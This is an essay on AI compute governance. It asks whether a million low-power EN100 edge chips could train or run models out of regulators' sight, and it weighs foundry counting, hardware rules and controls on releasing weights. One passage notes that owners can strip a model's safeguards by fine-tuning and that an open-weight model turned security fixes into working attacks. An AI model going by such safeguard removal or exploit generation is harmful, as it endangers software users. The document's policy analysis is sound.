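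Slow connections matter less than one might expect. In DiLoCo, a widely studied method for training over the internet, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. For a 2-billion-weight model at 16 bits, each site's changes total 4 GB, which takes over nine minutes to upload at 57 megabits per second, the average American upload speed. Sites can compress the changes before sending them and add what the compression left out to the next round's changes. Rahman reports that the Covenant-72B project compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. With that much compression, the upload would take about four seconds.

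Averaging a million copies of a model would be much harder. Copies that train on different data diverge, and their average can be worse than any of them. Rahman gives the example of two copies descending parallel valleys, whose average lands on the hill between them. In Rahman's simulated training runs, none with more than about 5,000 sites, this effect wastes between 10% and 85% of the computing. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies. A million is over 60,000 times as many, so nobody has good evidence of how such a run would behave.

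Splitting a larger model across several cards would avoid the limit of 2 billion weights, but the cards would have to exchange activations over the internet at every training step. A model the size of Covenant-72B (72.7 billion weights) would need 37 EN100s per copy. Under Rahman's cautious assumptions, errors from compressing the activations reduce efficiency to 56% when eight sites share a model. If every further link lost the same proportion, efficiency would fall to about 5% with 37 sites.

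Covenant-72B is also the largest published run of this kind. It used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about two-thirds as many as Llama 3 8B and a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Rahman still concludes that training over the internet could pass every existing compute threshold, but each site would have the power of up to 16 H100s and usually more than 1,000 GB of memory. This is a serious problem for governments that want to track training, but it involves small clusters of data-centre chips rather than laptops.

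New methods might change this. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into local objectives that consumer devices can work on without constant contact with each other. If that worked at scale, networks of small owners could train capable models, though they would still have to overcome the limits on memory and data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding that start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, but it is uncertain whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

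The fleet could contribute to training more easily by running inference to generate text, which a developer could use to train another model. With the 7-billion-weight model, a million cards could generate about 840 billion tokens a day. In 18 days, they could produce as much text as Llama 3 8B was trained on. But the same 920 H100s could generate it too, and the developer would not need a million owners to leave their laptops running.

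### What an observer would see

The table compares the fleet with 100,000 H100s in data centres, which have about the same peak arithmetic.

| Possible evidence | 100,000 H100s | One million EN100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 70 MW for the chips alone | 8.25 W in each place |
| Buildings | large sites with heavy cooling | homes, offices and vehicles |
| Purchases | about $2.5 billion of chips, mostly in large orders | many small sales |
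| Network traffic | requests and answers, if users are elsewhere | none needed to run a model |
| Cloud records | customers and usage, if the owner rents out the chips | none |
| Foundry output | a large order for advanced chips | thousands of wafers |

Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide because power-grid monitoring and satellite images reveal them. Neither method would detect an individual EN100. Even the fleet's total of 8.25 megawatts would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in a country's electricity use.

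Network traffic reveals little about local inference. The owner has to download the model only once, which takes about 13 minutes for a 30 GB model at the average American download speed. The download looks much like that of a video game to an internet provider. After that, the device can work offline. Rahman doubts that traffic monitoring would reliably detect even distributed training, since most traffic is encrypted.

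The biggest loss for tracking is cloud records. Ansari describes how compute providers can keep records, verify customers and enforce rules for governments. This is already harder for inference than for training, because providers handle many small, automated requests instead of a few long jobs. Keeping records of inference is also more intrusive, since a record of someone's questions reveals far more about them than a record that a company trained a model. With local inference, no provider is there to keep records, and many people will choose it for that reason.

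The foundry would still know how many chips it made. If EnCharge's EN100 chip measures 200 square millimetres, about 300 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so a million chips need more than 3,000 wafers even if none are faulty. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories and suppliers are involved in making high-end chips.

Production of edge chips is less concentrated. The EN100 uses ordinary low-power memory, and Peddie cites a press report that it is made on a 16-nanometre process, which more factories can run. Foundry records would show only how many chips were made, not where they are or what they run.

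### No provider to refuse, watch or withdraw

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse customers, monitor for misuse and switch the model off for everyone if it proves dangerous. It can't do any of this once people have the weights on their own devices. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because people can copy the weights like any other file.

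Owners can also remove a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. Controls outside the model, such as a provider's filter on requests, can survive fine-tuning, but only if the model runs on a platform that has them. Ansari examined 20 ways to oversee inference and found that commercial technology already supports 15 of them, but the evidence for this comes from commercial providers.

Open-weight models can already be used to do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. GLM-5.3 is probably much too large to run on one EN100. But if smaller models can do this within a year or so, software makers will have less time to deliver fixes before anyone with a good laptop can attempt such attacks.

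Low-power chips also make small clusters harder to notice. Rahman discusses a proposed international agreement that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Those 16 GPUs draw 11.2 kilowatts. About 160 EN100s would match their peak arithmetic speed but draw 1.3 kilowatts, less than an electric kettle. An inspector looking for unusual power use would be less likely to find them. This is probably the clearest way efficient analog hardware could make tracking harder than digital hardware does, although such a cluster would be far worse than the GPUs at generating text.

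### Phones and gaming GPUs got there first

Most of this problem exists without analog chips. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* notes that NVIDIA's gaming cards are readily available in shops and need no special infrastructure. It lists the RTX 5090's bandwidth as up to 1.8 TB per second, about 26 times the EN100's. About 38,000 of those cards would therefore generate text as fast as the million-device fleet. A 60-billion-weight model that generates 2.3 tokens per second on an EN100 could generate 60 per second on the gaming card.

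Phones have spread inference even further. Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone (Tunguz, 2026, *Pocket Power*). The flagship phone in Patel and Singh's example has slightly more memory bandwidth than the EN100, but much less memory. A million such phones would be a small fraction of one year's phone sales, so a million EN100s would add little to the amount of text that people can generate privately.

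The EN100 is better suited to image recognition in cameras, drones and robots than to chatbots. A fleet of these devices might be useful for surveillance or weapons even if its language models were mediocre. Neither training thresholds nor estimates of how far language models trail the frontier would reveal much about that risk.

Data centres keep a large advantage on the most demanding language tasks. For a job that requires a million tokens of reasoning, an EN100 would need about six hours with the mixture-of-experts model, or five days with a dense 60-billion-weight one. If the job could be split into independent parts, a data centre could divide it among 100 agents, each producing 100 tokens per second, and finish in under two minutes. Data centres are also improving quickly at this kind of work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while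 the total computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold.

Reasoning models gain capability by running for longer. Barnett argues that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, the necessary hardware may exist only in large clusters that governments can already monitor. A model that is dangerous after a few thousand tokens would be worse, because one copy on one machine could be enough.

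### Measures for neuromorphic chips

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, February 2026) argues that counting operations is a poor way to regulate neuromorphic systems because event-driven chips do so little arithmetic. It proposes that regulators require a published figure for the energy each edge accelerator uses per inference on a standard benchmark. In its example, a handwritten-digit test, Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules and GPUs of similar accuracy use 10 to 30 millijoules.

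This would help buyers compare chips, but it's a poor guide to what a device can do. Energy per token may be low because the chip is efficient or because the model is very simple. Dividing a device's power supply by its energy per token does give the maximum rate at which it can produce tokens. At 8.25 watts and 0.85 joules per token, an EN100 can't produce more than about 840,000 tokens a day with the 7-billion-weight model. This limit doesn't help a regulator find the device or learn what the tokens are for.

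Their other measure, the weight-change ratio, is for chips that keep learning after sale:

weight-change ratio = weights changed during a period / total weights

If a chip with one million weights changes 200 of them between two readings, the fraction changed is 0.0002. A sudden rise to 0.2 would suggest that the chip had started learning something new or someone had tampered with it. The owner or a regulator could then restrict the device without seeing the weights. This could be useful in a medical monitor or a car, where a safety test means little if the model changes afterwards.

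The proposed signal wouldn't help much with the million EN100s, which run finished models. It comes from the chip's own learning rule, so replacing the whole model with a more dangerous one might not trigger it. Someone would also have to collect the readings, which is difficult if the device stays offline.

Kashif and colleagues overstate how far neuromorphic chips escape existing rules. If a developer trains a model on GPUs and then moves it to a neuromorphic chip, the training still counts towards the legal thresholds. IBM's NorthPole, one of their main examples, runs ordinary matrix arithmetic with fixed weights. They credit it with about 73 times the H100's energy efficiency, but in that comparison NorthPole processes 28 requests at once and the GPU only one. Their argument is stronger for chips that learn continuously, because training on those chips has no clear end.

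### Rules inside the device

Kashif and colleagues also suggest building oversight into the hardware, for example with secure logs or a fixed limit on energy use. A stricter version would let a card run only models signed by an approved organisation. EnCharge could add such a check to a new product like the EN100 before selling many cards.

An energy limit would slow a student and an attacker equally. A signature check could target dangerous models more precisely, but it would stop owners from running models they had modified and give the approving organisation a lot of power. Neither rule would affect the phones and GPUs people already own. If only new analog cards were restricted, anyone who wanted to avoid the restriction would buy a gaming GPU.

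*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a more general objection from Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over all computing. This overstates the difficulty of governing large data centres, which governments can find and inspect, but rules for every laptop would require that kind of control. Barnett, who favours strong restrictions on AI development, also warns that monitoring every small cluster able to run a dangerous model could be prohibitively difficult.

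### Counting chips at the foundry

Counting AI accelerators is cheaper and less intrusive than tracking them. A foundry could report how many it makes for each customer without recording who finally buys them. Regulators would then know whether there were ten thousand EN100s or ten million, and would have a starting point if they later decided to track large resales.

The count should include memory as well as arithmetic. Rahman recommends adding a memory limit to the rules for registering clusters, because memory determines how large a model a cluster can train. About 160 EN100s match 16 H100s in arithmetic, but only 40 are needed to match them in memory, so a memory limit would apply to much smaller groups of these cards.

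A registry like this is worthwhile for large collections of cards and for exports, but it can't do much about single devices. Regulators would also have to decide whether to include phone processors, which contain AI accelerators too. Excluding them would miss most edge hardware, but including them would add hundreds of millions of chips that each carry little risk.

### Deciding before the weights are public

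Controls on releasing weights apply to a few developers instead of a million owners, and they work the same way whether a model runs on analog cards, phones or GPUs. Before developers publish a model's weights, a government could require them to test the model for dangerous abilities, including after fine-tuning. Models that passed would remain available for private use.

Researchers, small companies and people with sensitive data all benefit from open-weight models, and a cautious regulator might block useful ones. A US law alone also wouldn't prevent releases like Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data from May, which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ansari cites Gomes's argument that restricting open weights without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. That is a reason to count chips as well, but hardware rules can't recover weights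 that people have already copied.

Release controls also have to work quickly. About four months after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, a developer might publish a large model with the same ability, which other people could then compress or use to train smaller ones. Governments would have to decide whether to restrict its release within those four months, before most edge devices could run anything comparable. The lag for consumer hardware suggests that a similar model would run on a card like the EN100 6 to 12 months after the closed model first showed the ability.
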